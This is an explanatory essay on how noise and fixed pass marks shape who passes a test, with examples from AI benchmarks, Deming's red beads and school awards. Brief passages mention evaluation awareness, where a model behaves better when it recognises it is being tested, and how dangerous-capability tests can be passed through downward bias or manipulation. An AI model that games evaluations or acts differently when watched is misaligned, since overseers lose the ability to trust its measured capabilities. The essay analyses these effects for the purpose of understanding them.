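# Noisy Outcomes and Fixed Pass Marks: What a Threshold Selects For

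## Score, noise and pass mark: the quantities involved

A pass mark, or threshold, is a fixed score at which a verdict changes. Schools award certificates for scores above one, journals look for statistical results beyond one, and AI companies check new models against several before release. In each case, an examiner measures something that varies by degree, with some error, and reports only which side of the threshold the result fell on. The verdict is more reliable when the error is small compared with the distance to the threshold.

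Psychologists worked out the basic vocabulary for human tests in the early twentieth century, under the name of classical test theory. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement, applies the same theory to AI models. It splits an observed score into a stable part and an accidental part:

y = q + noise

A candidate is whatever is being tested, such as a student, a school, a scientific study or an AI model. Its score on one occasion is y. Its true quality, q, is the average score it would get over infinitely many fair, unmanipulated tests. Nobody observes q directly. Noise is whatever moves a single score above or below q, and the standard deviation, σ (sigma), measures its typical size. If the noise follows a bell curve, about two thirds of a candidate's scores fall within one σ of q.

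Now add a pass mark T. The margin is the distance from the mark to the candidate's true quality, q − T, which is negative for a candidate who ought to fail. Dividing the margin by the noise gives the margin-to-noise ratio, z, and for bell-shaped noise that ratio alone fixes the chance of passing:

chance of passing = Φ((q − T)/σ) = Φ(z)

Φ (phi) is the share of a bell curve below a given point, measured in standard deviations from the centre. A candidate whose true quality is exactly at the mark has z = 0 and passes half the time. At z = 1, true quality is one standard deviation of the noise above the mark, and the chance of passing is 84%. At z = −1, it is one standard deviation below, and the candidate still passes 16% of the time, or about one time in six. The effect of a margin in points depends on σ. A candidate 5 points above the mark is almost certain to pass if σ is 1, but passes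 69% of the time if σ is 10.

### How large the noise is in AI scores

Most AI tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks on which the score is the percentage solved. For a score of that kind, two numbers give a first estimate of σ, known as the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of questions the model gets right on average and n is the number of questions. With 100 questions and p = 50%, the result is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, draws the consequence: a model with 52 right answers out of 100 is not reliably better than one with 50. HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 programming problems, has a standard error of about 4 points at the same score. The square root makes precision expensive, since halving the error takes four times as many questions. Miller's *Adding Error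 Bars to Evals* (2024) urged developers to print the standard error and the number of questions beside every score.

The formula combines two sources of noise that Wang separates: the choice of questions and the variation in a model's answers to the same question. For example, two models could both average 50%, one by always solving the same half of all possible questions and the other by having a 50% chance on each. If both retake the same 100 questions, the first repeats its score exactly, while the second's score moves by about 5 points. On 100 new questions, both scores move by about 5 points. Rerunning the same test therefore averages away the variation in answers but not the noise from the choice of questions.

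That draw matters most when hard questions are few. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises each model by a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model has an even chance of success. When METR revised its collection of tasks in January 2026, increasing it from 170 to 228, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributed the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. In a note two months later, METR (2026) called the selection of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in its estimates, often a factor of two in both directions. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the collection, cut the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, though most models' horizons moved by only 5 to 10%.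 A modest change in success rates can shift a time horizon a long way, so these swings look larger than they would if measured as success rates.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured run-to-run variation directly in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested twelve configurations of AI agents, meaning models that work through many steps with software tools, running each ten times on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero did not remove the variation, and some standard deviations still exceeded 1.5 points. Small differences in how the servers compute an answer can make two runs diverge early, and the agent then pursues different solutions.

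One of those agents averaged 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point across runs. The standard-error formula gives 2.1 points for 500 tasks at that score, so reruns alone would have shown less than half of the noise. Wang found that variation in answers is usually the larger part of the noise when two models are compared on identical questions, because the difficulty they share cancels out. A pass mark compares one model with a fixed number, so that cancellation doesn't occur. The question draw drops out only if the examiner cares about those exact questions and no others. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* similarly separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from "generalized accuracy" over the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is close to what true quality means here, and it has the wider error bars.

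AI models now often grade other models' answers when no program can check them. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had one such grader judge the same answers ten times at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, 4.9% of its verdicts flipped between identical runs; for other graders the rate ranged from 0.13% to nearly 10%. Most of those flips cancelled out over a whole benchmark, and with the main grader no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that use tools and images, graded the same outputs three times and found standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points in two models' scores.

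Disagreement between graders is a bigger problem than the wording of their instructions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI graders label 141 model responses as safe or unsafe. Their disagreements over particular responses accounted for 44% of the total variance, while the wording of the grading instructions accounted for about 4%. The disagreement came mainly from a small set of borderline responses, and the graders were unanimous on most of the others.

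The largest figures come from the test settings, especially the harness (or scaffold), the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), changing only the harness raised one Claude Opus model's score from 56% to 84% on a set of assistant tasks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found smaller differences when it ran three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. Two models' scores barely changed, and the third scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower under one harness than under the others.

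The computing resources available during a test also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found a 6-point gap on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the tightest and most generous resource allowances, with the same model, harness and tasks. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, the gap was 1.54 points. Anthropic adds that such differences come on top of the ordinary standard error. When sources of noise are independent, their squares add. For example, if a 50% score on 500 questions has 2.2 points of noise and haphazard settings contribute another 2, the total is √(2.2² + 2²) ≈ 3 points.

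### Noise and bias

Settings count as noise only when they vary by accident from one test to the next. If an examiner uses the same weak harness every time, the scores are consistently too low, which is bias. Stanford AIMS Lab compares this to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

Averaging reduces noise but leaves bias unchanged. The mean of k independent tests, each with noise σ and bias b, has noise σ/√k, so a candidate of true quality q passes a mark of T with probability Φ((q + b − T)/(σ/√k)). A candidate with a true quality of 58 should fail when the pass mark is 60. If the noise is 10 and there is no bias, it passes 42% of the time on one test and 2% of the time on the average of 100. If each test is biased upwards by 4 points, it wrongly passes 58% of the time on one test and 98% of the time on the average of 100, so more testing makes the error more likely.

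In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve AI graders each scored essays from a Brazilian exam three times, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Two graders whose scores tracked the human marks about equally well could differ in severity by up to 219 points on the same essays. Repeating the scoring made a grader's score more stable but no more accurate. Calibrating the graders against a sample of human-marked essays reduced the worst-case share of wrongful fails at a cut-off score from 56% to 10%.

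The same error can be bias or noise, depending on how graders are chosen. A single grader's harshness biases every score it gives, but if the examiner draws graders at random from a large pool, harshness becomes noise, and averaging over more graders reduces it. Messing finds that the usual error bars reflect the number of questions but ignore the choice of grader and instructions, so adding questions narrows the interval without moving it nearer the truth. In the safety test, intervals meant to contain the right value 95% of the time did so 80% of the time.

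Manipulation means raising the chance of a pass without raising the quality the test is meant to measure. It often works by biasing the score or by picking the best of several noisy results. A model may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better than it otherwise would. Repeating the test under the same conditions would not remove that bias.

### When the low score is the pass

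A pass, in all of this, is the verdict that the tested party wants. In an exam that means a high score. In a dangerous-capability test it means a low one. Such a test asks whether an AI model can do something harmful enough to require stronger safeguards, and a developer whose model stays below the mark, often one written into the company's own safety policy, avoids those safeguards. The margin then becomes T − q, and

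chance of passing = Φ((T − q)/σ)

When a model passes by scoring below the mark, every result about high pass marks applies with the sign reversed. With a mark of 60 and noise of 10, a model whose true capability is 65 ought to fail, but it passes 31% of the time. Bias that lowers scores now helps a model pass, so a clumsy harness that would make it lose its place on a coding leaderboard makes it more likely to pass here.

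Behaviour tests examine how a model acts, for example whether it stays within its instructions and reports its work truthfully. Many of them count failures, so a lower score is better, and the failures may be rare. If a model misbehaves in 1% of trials, a test of 100 trials has a standard error of 1 point, as large as the rate itself. The bell curve is also a poor approximation this close to zero. Calculated directly, the chance that the model completes all 100 trials without a failure is 37%. Broadwater (2026) found in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that models with similar scores on a shallow safety test, with three answers per prompt, could have substantially different failure rates when given the same prompts many more times. Some of the deeper tests also ran at higher temperatures, so sampling luck doesn't explain all of that difference.

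### An example population

In an invented population of candidates, true quality averages 50, with a standard deviation of 5. The noise is 10 for everyone, and scores at or above the pass mark of 60 pass. The standard-error formula gives noise of 10 for a 25-question test with an expected score of 50%, so this example represents a short exam, which is far noisier than a benchmark of 500 tasks run under fixed settings.

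| True quality | Share of candidates at or above it | Margin | z | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 84% | −15 | −1.5 | 7% |
| 50 | 50% | −10 | −1 | 16% |
| 55 | 16% | −5 | −0.5 | 31% |
| 60 | 2.3% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 65 | 0.1% | 5 | 0.5 | 69% |

The test's reliability, r, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true quality. True quality contributes a variance of 5² = 25 and noise contributes 10² = 100, so r = 25/125 = 0.2.

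Figures like these lead many people to suspect that when noise is large relative to the margin, passing reflects luck and manipulation more than quality. Messing makes a version of this argument about AI, warning that developers can optimise against measurement noise instead of improving their models. The role of luck can be calculated from the sizes of the noise and the margin, but the role of manipulation depends on what candidates can do to a score and what they must give up to do it. Quality still affects who passes a noisy test. In the example population, a candidate of quality 65 is ten times as likely to pass as a candidate of quality 45, but there are very few candidates of quality 65.

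## How much of a pass is luck

Candidates that pass a noisy test are, on average, both better and luckier than the population they came from. When quality and noise are independent and both follow a bell curve, a fraction r of the passing group's average score advantage comes from quality and the remaining 1 − r comes from luck, where r is the test's reliability.

### The average quality of those who pass

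Let μ be the population's average quality, τ the standard deviation of quality and σ the noise. Scores then have a standard deviation s, where s² = τ² + σ², and r = τ²/s². A candidate far above average has probably had some good luck, so the best estimate of its true quality lies closer to the average than its score does:

expected quality at score y = μ + r(y − μ)

The slope is r because differences in quality account for that share of the variance in scores. The same straight line holds at every score, so it also holds for the average of any group that an examiner picks by score alone:

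passers' average quality = μ + r × (passers' average score − μ)

Noise accounts for the rest of the passers' lead over the population, a share of 1 − r. Raising the pass mark increases that lead but does not change the share due to luck.

The size of the lead does depend on the mark:

passers' average score = μ + s × φ(k)/(1 − Φ(k)), with k = (T − μ)/s

Here φ(k) is the height of the bell curve at k, and 1 − Φ(k) is the share of candidates who pass. In the example population, with an average of 50, a quality spread of 5, noise of 10 and a mark of 60, s is 11.2 and k is 0.89. About 19% pass. Their average score is 66.1, which is 16.1 points above the population average. Quality accounts for a fifth of that lead, so their average true quality is 53.2. If the mark rises to 70, 3.7% pass. Their average score is 74.5 and their average quality is 54.9, so luck still accounts for 80% of their lead.

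Swapping the two spreads leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so an examiner with only one score per candidate could not tell the two cases apart, even though the candidates who pass are very different.

| | Noisy exam | Accurate exam |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of quality | 5 | 10 |
| Noise | 10 | 5 |
| Reliability (r) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Share who pass | 19% | 19% |
| Passers' average score | 66.1 | 66.1 |
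| Passers' average true quality | 53.2 | 62.9 |
| Passers whose true quality is 60 or more | 7% | 67% |
| Passers who would pass an independent retest | 27% | 64% |

The share 1 − r describes an average lead, not the share of passes that are undeserved. On the noisy exam, luck accounts for 80% of the lead, but 93% of the passers have a true quality below the mark. On the accurate exam, the figures are 20% and 33%.

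A retest shows how much of a pass was luck. A candidate's quality is the same on both tests but the noise is new, so the correlation between the two scores across the population is r. On the noisy exam, 18.6% of candidates pass the first test and 5.0% pass both, so those who pass the first have a 27% chance of passing again, compared with 19% for a candidate picked at random. Their average score falls from 66.1 to 53.2 on the retest because the new noise averages zero. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. For the same reason, the average score of the candidates who failed the first test rises from 46.3 to 49.3, even though they learned nothing in between.

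The same effect occurs when a low score counts as a pass. Models that score below a danger threshold are, on average, more capable than their scores suggest.

A test's reliability depends on the population taking it. The first estimate of noise on a 500-question benchmark was about 2 points. If the quality of the AI models tested has a standard deviation of 10 points, r is 100/104, and luck accounts for about 4% of the passers' lead. If the standard deviation is only 1 point, the same benchmark has an r of 0.2, like the noisy exam. A benchmark can therefore separate strong models from weak ones very well but be a poor guide to which strong model is best.

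*Photons = Tokens* (2026) derives the same split for benchmark scores but calls the noise share "pure gaming". That name assumes too much, because the calculation involves no gaming. The noise share would be just as large among candidates that had never seen the test or its pass mark, and any manipulation would be an additional effect.

### When all the candidates are equal

If candidates don't differ in quality, r is zero and the whole lead is luck. The statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this case with a box of beads in his management seminars from the early 1980s. *The Experiment on Red Beads* (Neave, 2021) gives a full account of one run at a company in the west of Ireland. The box held 3,000 white beads and 750 red ones. Six volunteers took turns mixing the beads and dipping in a paddle with 50 hollows, and the red beads on the paddle counted as defects. The "foreman", played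 by Neave, trained them at length in the correct angle of the paddle and set a quota of no more than five red beads. He praised good results, criticised bad ones and announced that he would fire the three worst workers after three rounds.

In 24 draws, one worker met the quota once, with three red beads. A random draw of 50 beads from a box that is one-fifth red meets it about 5% of the time, or roughly once in 24 draws. After three rounds, the foreman kept the three workers with the fewest red beads, who had averaged 8.8 per draw, and dismissed the other three, who had averaged 10.7. Selection had given the remaining workers a lead of almost two beads, but when they then worked double shifts they averaged 10.0, the number expected by chance.

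The foreman had an explanation for each result. He said the best worker, the plant manager, had special potential, and he blamed the man's poor second round on workmates who had "got at" him. He credited a better third round to the threat of dismissal. On Neave's control chart, all 24 results fell between 1.4 and 18.2, the limits that mark the normal range of variation. The chart therefore gave no reason to look for a special cause behind any of them.

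Deming's own run in Massachusetts in February 1985, reproduced by the accounting professor James R. Martin, looks even more like learning. The daily total of red beads fell from 71 to 51, then 50, then 48. One worker, Pat, drew 17 red beads on the first day, the worst result of all, and 5 on the second. Deming warned his audience not to assume that the average must settle at ten. The four paddles he used over the decades had long-run averages of 11.3, 9.6, 9.2 and 9.4, a bias that perhaps arose because red and white beads differ slightly in size and fit the hollows differently. If each hollow fills independently, a worker with the 11.3 paddle meets the quota 2% of the time and a worker with the 9.2 paddle 8% of the time, so the choice of paddle alone can multiply the pass rate by four.

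The Deming Institute's *Red Bead Experiment* concludes that rating and ranking people on such results is a fallacy. That is plainly right for the beads, but it applies to real workers only to the extent that their true quality is similar, which the exercise assumes and cannot test.

In a comment under Moore's *Deming's Famous Red Bead Experiment With A Twist* (2010), the trainer Rip Stauffer recalls running the exercise with 30 or 40 groups, none of which cheated. One day his partner, acting as foreman, openly pocketed part of the best worker's bonus. Workers then began to hide red beads, and inspectors began to report low counts. The two trainers alternated for another 50 or 60 classes, and by Stauffer's account people cheated in every class that saw the foreman steal and in none of the others. This is one man's memory, but it fits the exercise, in which workers could change their scores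 only by cheating.

### School awards in North Carolina and California

Luck plays a smaller part in schools' test scores than in the beads, but a larger part than in a good exam. By 2002 nearly every American state held public schools accountable for their test scores, and 27 states attached rewards or sanctions. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, used several years of North Carolina data to find out how much of a school's score persists from year to year.

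Differences between schools make up only 10 to 15% of the variance in pupils' scores, and the median American elementary school has 69 pupils per grade, so a few unusually able or unruly children can shift its average. For a school of that size, the 95% confidence interval for one year's average runs from about the 25th to the 75th percentile of similar schools. In a companion article, Kane and Staiger (2002) also cite one-off events that affect a whole class or school at once, such as a flu outbreak or a dog barking outside on the day of the test.

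Kane and Staiger measured the noise by checking whether changes in a school's scores tended to reverse the next year. If scores were pure noise around a constant, an unusually good year would produce a rise and then, on average, an equal fall, and successive changes would have a correlation of −0.5. If every change were permanent, the correlation would be 0. The actual correlation for fourth-grade maths was −0.37, which is 74% of −0.5, so about 74% of the variance in year-to-year changes was temporary. The share was 90% for "gains", the average progress of the same pupils over a school year.

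A school's plain average score was fairly stable, but its gains were less so. Temporary factors made up 27% of the variance in average scores among the smallest fifth of schools and 13% among the largest fifth, compared with 56% and 34% for gains. In the terms used above, these shares are values of 1 − r. If scores follow a bell curve, luck accounts for more than half of the lead of the small schools that stand out for their gains. Some of the "temporary" part is real but unrepeatable, since a disruptive pupil does reduce what a class learns that year. The stable part of a plain average may also reflect which families live nearby more than how well the school teaches. Using gains reduces that bias but adds noise.

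Each year, North Carolina honoured the 25 schools with the largest gains. Between 1997 and 2000, 27.7% of the smallest tenth of elementary schools won this award at least once, 23 times the rate among the largest tenth. Small schools' mean gains in maths did not differ significantly from those of large schools, but they had more than four times the variance. When averages are similar, the schools whose scores vary most are the most likely to reach a very high mark. Small schools were also over-represented at the bottom. All but one of the elementary schools to which the state sent assistance teams were among the smallest 40%.

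People explain such results as readily as the bead foreman did. When Massachusetts published its scores in November 1999, Provincetown had improved more than anywhere else, though the detailed results listed only 22 pupils there. The *Boston Globe* ran a long story on the changes in the town's teaching.

Luck can also cause a fail. Early versions of the federal No Child Left Behind Act would have penalised any school that did not improve every year. In North Carolina, the share of pupils proficient in maths rose from 55% to 70% between 1994 and 1999, yet only 11% of schools improved in maths five years running, and fewer than 2% did so in maths and reading together. Congress changed the rule after an early analysis showed that almost every school in the country would have failed at some point.

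Noise worked against small schools in California's awards, where most schools could beat the mark. To win, a school had to reach an improvement target overall and for each sizeable ethnic or low-income group among its pupils. Kane and Staiger compare this to flipping a coin for each group and giving the award only if every coin lands heads. Among the smallest fifth of schools, racially mixed ones were little more than half as likely to win as homogeneous ones, even though their scores had grown slightly more (36.0 points against 33.4).

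### When noise improves the average

On the noisy exam, noise lowers the average quality of those who pass. If the examiner could see true quality, 2.3% would pass, and their average quality would be 61.9 instead of 53.2. With a pass mark as easy as California's, noise can raise the average instead. Lu and Smits (2026) work out exactly when this happens in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*.

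Suppose that quality has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the mark is 35.

| Noise | Share who pass | Passers' average quality | Selection loss per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 51.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 86% | 51.9 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 80% | 52.0 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 68% | 51.7 | 3.9 |

For independent, bell-shaped quality and noise, Lu and Smits prove that adding noise can raise the passers' average quality only if more than 79.95% of candidates would pass without it. The average then rises with the noise until the pass rate has dropped to 79.95%. It rises because most candidates start above the mark, so noise pushes more of them below it than it lifts above it. Those pushed out are mainly candidates whose true quality is only just good enough, and losing them raises the average of the rest. Noise also loosens the link between score and quality, which lowers the average, and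 beyond that point this effect is larger and the average falls.

A noisier test can raise the passers' average and still be a worse test. Lu and Smits measure each mistake by the distance between the candidate's true quality and the mark, so rejecting someone just above the mark counts for little and rejecting someone far above it counts for a lot. Averaged over everyone tested, this selection loss never falls as noise grows. If an error has pushed a good candidate's score below the mark, enlarging that error only pushes the score further down, so more noise can create new mistakes but can't correct old ones. In the table, the passers' average improves by 0.6 points while the loss climbs to 1.8.

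The paradox also depends on the pass mark being fixed. If the examiner instead passes the top-scoring 80%, noise of 15 lowers the passers' average from about 53.5 to about 52. Lu and Smits prove that, at a fixed pass rate and for distributions of any shape, scaling up the same error never increases the share of passers who truly meet any given standard.

The 80% figure depends on error being unrelated to quality. If better candidates also tend to get luckier scores, noise can raise the average quality of those who pass whenever more than half would have passed without it. Most entrance exams and journals pass far fewer than half, so noise lowers the average there, as it ordinarily does. On tests that nearly everyone passes, such as licensing tests and safety inspections, a rising average could mislead, because the test may have become less accurate rather than more demanding.

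### When a stricter mark lowers the average

When the noise is bell-shaped, raising the mark improves the quality of those who pass, but slowly. Lagziel and Lehrer (2019) show in *A Bias of Screening* that with other kinds of noise, a higher mark can lower that quality, and they illustrate this with a journal editor.

Of the papers the editor receives, 10% deserve a C+, 40% a B−, 40% a B+ and 10% an A−. Referees grade a paper correctly 80% of the time. Otherwise they are two grades too generous or two grades too harsh, with equal probability. If the editor publishes only papers graded A or higher, 5% get in. No paper deserves an A or higher, so the referees were too generous to all of them, and four in five deserve only a B+. If the editor lowers the bar to A−, another 8% get in, all of them A− papers that the referees graded correctly, so the journal publishes more papers and their average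 quality rises.

This reversal happens because there are four times as many B+ papers as A− papers, so even a small rate of generous errors moves enough B+ papers up to dominate the top grades. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that for any distribution of quality with an upper and a lower limit, some unbiased noise produces this reversal, and the variance of that noise can be tiny. *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening* (Heinsalu, 2020) extends the result to exponential and Pareto distributions, which have no upper limit.

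However, the reversal is shown only for some kinds of noise, and the proofs rely on errors that are usually absent and occasionally large. The reversal cannot happen if a higher score always indicates higher quality, as it does with normal noise. It also cannot happen at marks far enough below the population average, and the drop in quality can never exceed the range of the noise. Editors and examiners therefore have reason to worry about it mainly when the mark is demanding and the test is usually accurate but occasionally badly wrong.

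Many tests have small errors most of the time and large ones occasionally. Suppose that quality averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and that ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. In 1% of tests, a fault also shifts the score by 30 points, up or down with equal probability. (A change of harness alone moved one Claude Opus model's score by about that much.) Raising the pass mark from 60 to 70 cuts the pass rate from 3.6% to 0.5% and lowers the passers' average quality from 59.0 to 50.7. Almost nobody reaches 70 without a fault, so 98% of those who pass at that mark benefited from one, and faults are equally likely for good and bad candidates. The error's overall standard deviation is 3.6 points, less than the spread of quality, and reliability (r) is a respectable 0.66, so an examiner who checked only reliability would miss the problem.

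Lagziel and Lehrer (2022) later found in *Screening Dominance* that adding a second source of noise, as random as a coin toss, can sometimes improve selection by a threshold. This is consistent with Lu and Smits, who make an existing error larger. Adding a coin toss changes the shape of the error, which was the source of the editor's trouble.

### Heavy tails and Goodhart's law

In the example of the 30-point fault, an even higher pass mark would eventually help, because a candidate would need both a fault and real quality to reach it. If faults can be of any size, raising the mark may never help. A distribution has a heavy tail when the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, so an error twice as large is less likely, but not drastically less likely.

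With normal noise, a huge error is so improbable that a very high score most likely reflects both quality and luck, whereas with heavy-tailed noise it more likely reflects one enormous error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results for the case where quality and error are independent. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the passers' average quality falls back to the population average as the pass mark rises without limit, so luck's share of their lead approaches 100% instead of staying at 1 − r. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the passers' average quality grows without limit as the mark rises.

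Goodhart's law is the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. People usually quote it about manipulation, but selection alone can spoil a measure, as it does here. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak form of the law, in which stricter selection stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. When the errors in the scores are normally distributed, only a very weak form appears, and the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers fades towards zero extremely slowly. Errors that follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, can produce the strong form. In one of their calculations, the standard deviation of the errors is 1/256 that of quality, which would ordinarily be considered negligible. Yet as the pass mark rises, the passers' average quality first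 improves, then drops sharply until it equals the population average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use results of this kind to derive a rough limit on how selective to be when errors may have heavy tails. If score and quality have a correlation of 0.9, picking fewer than about the top half could be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures describe a bad case and would be far too pessimistic for normally distributed errors. The problem also disappears if quality has the heavier tail, because an extreme score then usually comes from an extreme candidate.

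Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two reward models, which are AI models that grade another model's answers during its training. They had the reward models score tens of thousands of texts, some random strings and some written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, and one was ambiguous. A percentage score also has a floor and a ceiling, so strictly speaking its error can't have a heavy tail. The practical question is whether more candidates reach the pass mark through large errors than through excellence.

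Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, tested this for a common use of reward models, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the best. This resembles setting a mark that about one answer in N can clear. In simulations with N up to 512, the quality of the chosen answer kept rising when errors were normally distributed, levelled off when their tails were somewhat heavier, and rose and then fell when they were clearly heavy-tailed. Errors with mildly heavy tails must in theory cause the same decline, but had not done so by N = 512. An examiner can therefore use a flawed score safely for years and run into the problem only after becoming more selective.

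Gui and colleagues tested several reward models on real pools of answers from five kinds of task, and found that such declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. They also produced a decline on a set of maths problems by showing a reward model the answers without the questions. The share of its choices that were correct was highest when it picked from 4 answers, and was 6 percentage points lower when it picked from 256.

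Apart from the experiments, all these results on heavy tails assume that a candidate's error is independent of its quality. Kwa and colleagues concede that this seems untrue of real reward models. Without that assumption, even normally distributed noise can be harmful. If the worst candidates have the noisiest scores, they eventually fill the top places, and Gui and colleagues show that strict selection then does worse than picking at random. In one simulation where this happened, the score still ranked pairs of candidates correctly 83% of the time.

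## Why a pass mark favours candidates whose scores vary widely

Most of the calculations so far used the same noise for every candidate. When noise differs, a worse candidate can be more likely to pass than a better one. At a pass mark of 60, a candidate of quality 58 with noise of 2 has a margin-to-noise ratio (z) of −1 and passes 16% of the time. A candidate of quality 50 with noise of 20 has a z of −0.5 and passes 31% of the time, almost twice as often.

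A candidate's chance of passing is Φ((q − T)/σ), where σ is the noise. More noise moves the fraction towards zero and the chance of passing towards 50%, which helps candidates below the mark and hurts those above it.

| True quality | Noise of 2 | Noise of 10 | Noise of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | under 0.1% | 16% | 31% |
| 58 | 16% | 42% | 46% |
| 60 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 62 | 84% | 58% | 54% |
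| 70 | over 99.9% | 84% | 69% |

An increase in noise can improve a candidate's chance of passing more than an equal increase in quality. Differentiating the formula shows that, for small increases, the effect of noise is −z times the effect of quality. A candidate with a quality of 50 and noise of 5 is two standard deviations below the mark and passes 2.3% of the time. One more point of quality raises that to 3.6%, while one more point of noise raises it to 4.8%.

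Shortening a test has the same effect as adding noise. Someone who can answer 55% of all possible questions has a 38% chance of reaching 60% on a test of 25 questions, but only about a 2.5% chance on a test of 400.

Some candidates, like the small schools in North Carolina, have widely varying scores through no choice of their own. Others can choose how much risk to take, and they gain from risk only if their quality is below the mark. In the population with an average quality of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, if everyone has noise of 2, 3.2% pass and the average quality of those who pass is 60.4. If each candidate can instead choose between noise of 2 and noise of 20, everyone below the mark chooses 20 and everyone above it chooses 2. Then 32% pass, and their average quality falls below 52. Choosing the higher noise therefore counts as manipulation, even if it breaks no rule.

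### Groups with unequal noise

Economists have studied unequal noise mainly in hiring and university admissions. Edmund Phelps proposed in 1972 that employers might judge some groups of workers less accurately than others, and used this to explain racial differences in wages. One reason for the difference in accuracy, according to *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022), is that interviewers estimate quality less precisely for candidates from backgrounds they know less about.

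*Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) models how the nature of a job could widen this gap. Employers combine an objective signal, which is equally noisy for everyone, with a subjective one, which is noisier for minority applicants. The difference in variance between the two groups' overall evaluations is then

variance gap = E² × B × Δ

where E is the weight on the subjective signal, B is that signal's variance for majority applicants, and Δ is the proportion by which its variance is greater for minority applicants. If B and Δ stay the same, doubling the weight on subjective impressions quadruples the gap.

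Whether the noisier group gains or loses depends on how the examiner uses the scores. Suppose two groups of equal size both have an average quality of 50 with a standard deviation of 5, but the noise is 5 in one group and 15 in the other. The table compares three rules that each pass 17% of all candidates.

| Rule | Mark for low-noise group | Mark for high-noise group | Low-noise group passing | High-noise group passing | Passers' average quality |
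|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mark for everyone | 60 | 60 | 8% | 26% | 53.0 |
| Equal pass rates | 56.7 | 65.0 | 17% | 17% | 53.8 |
| Highest expected quality | 54.5 | 72.4 | 26% | 8% | 54.1 |

With the same mark for everyone, the high-noise group gets 77% of the passes, although the groups are equally good. This happens only because the mark is above the average. At a mark of 40, 92% of the low-noise group and 74% of the high-noise group would pass, so the high-noise group would be under-represented.

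An examiner who knows how noisy each group's scores are can select better candidates by shrinking each score towards the average according to its reliability, then passing those with the highest expected quality. This rule reverses which group has the higher pass rate. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) proves that when fewer than half of the candidates get in, such an examiner passes a smaller share of the high-variance group than of the other group. It also finds that guaranteeing each group a minimum selection rate improves on ranking everyone by raw score. In the table, equal pass rates raise the passers' average quality by 0.8 points.

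The rule that gives the best average can be harsh on individuals. A candidate with a true quality of 60 passes 87% of the time in the low-noise group but about 20% of the time in the high-noise group, solely because the examiner measures the high-noise group less accurately.

These results assume that the candidates' quality is fixed. Emelianov and his co-authors instead model candidates who can work to raise their quality, and an examiner who selects a fixed fraction of them by expected quality. If the reward is large and effort is equally hard for both groups, the high-noise candidates work harder on average and the low-noise candidates are under-represented. If effort is harder for one group, that group is under-represented whatever the noise. When rewards are small and few candidates get in, the high-noise group is under-represented. The effects of noise reverse if the examiner ignores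 group membership, so the size of the noise alone does not predict which group will be under-represented.

A group can also be disadvantaged at one stage and favoured at another. In the model of *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026), a group with less informative signals is approved less often during screening. But a decision-maker who has only one application slot and must choose beforehand which group to invite strictly prefers that group. The paper concludes that a disparity at a single stage need not be evidence of discrimination.

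### Roy's safety-first rule

The economist A. D. Roy analysed the choice of risk in 1952 from the standpoint of an investor who wants above all to avoid a disaster. Pav (2015), in *Safety Third*, sets out the argument. The investor names a disastrous level of return, T, and compares assets by their average return, μ, and standard deviation, σ. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, limits the chance of disaster when μ is above T:

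chance of a return at or below T ≤ (σ/(μ − T))²

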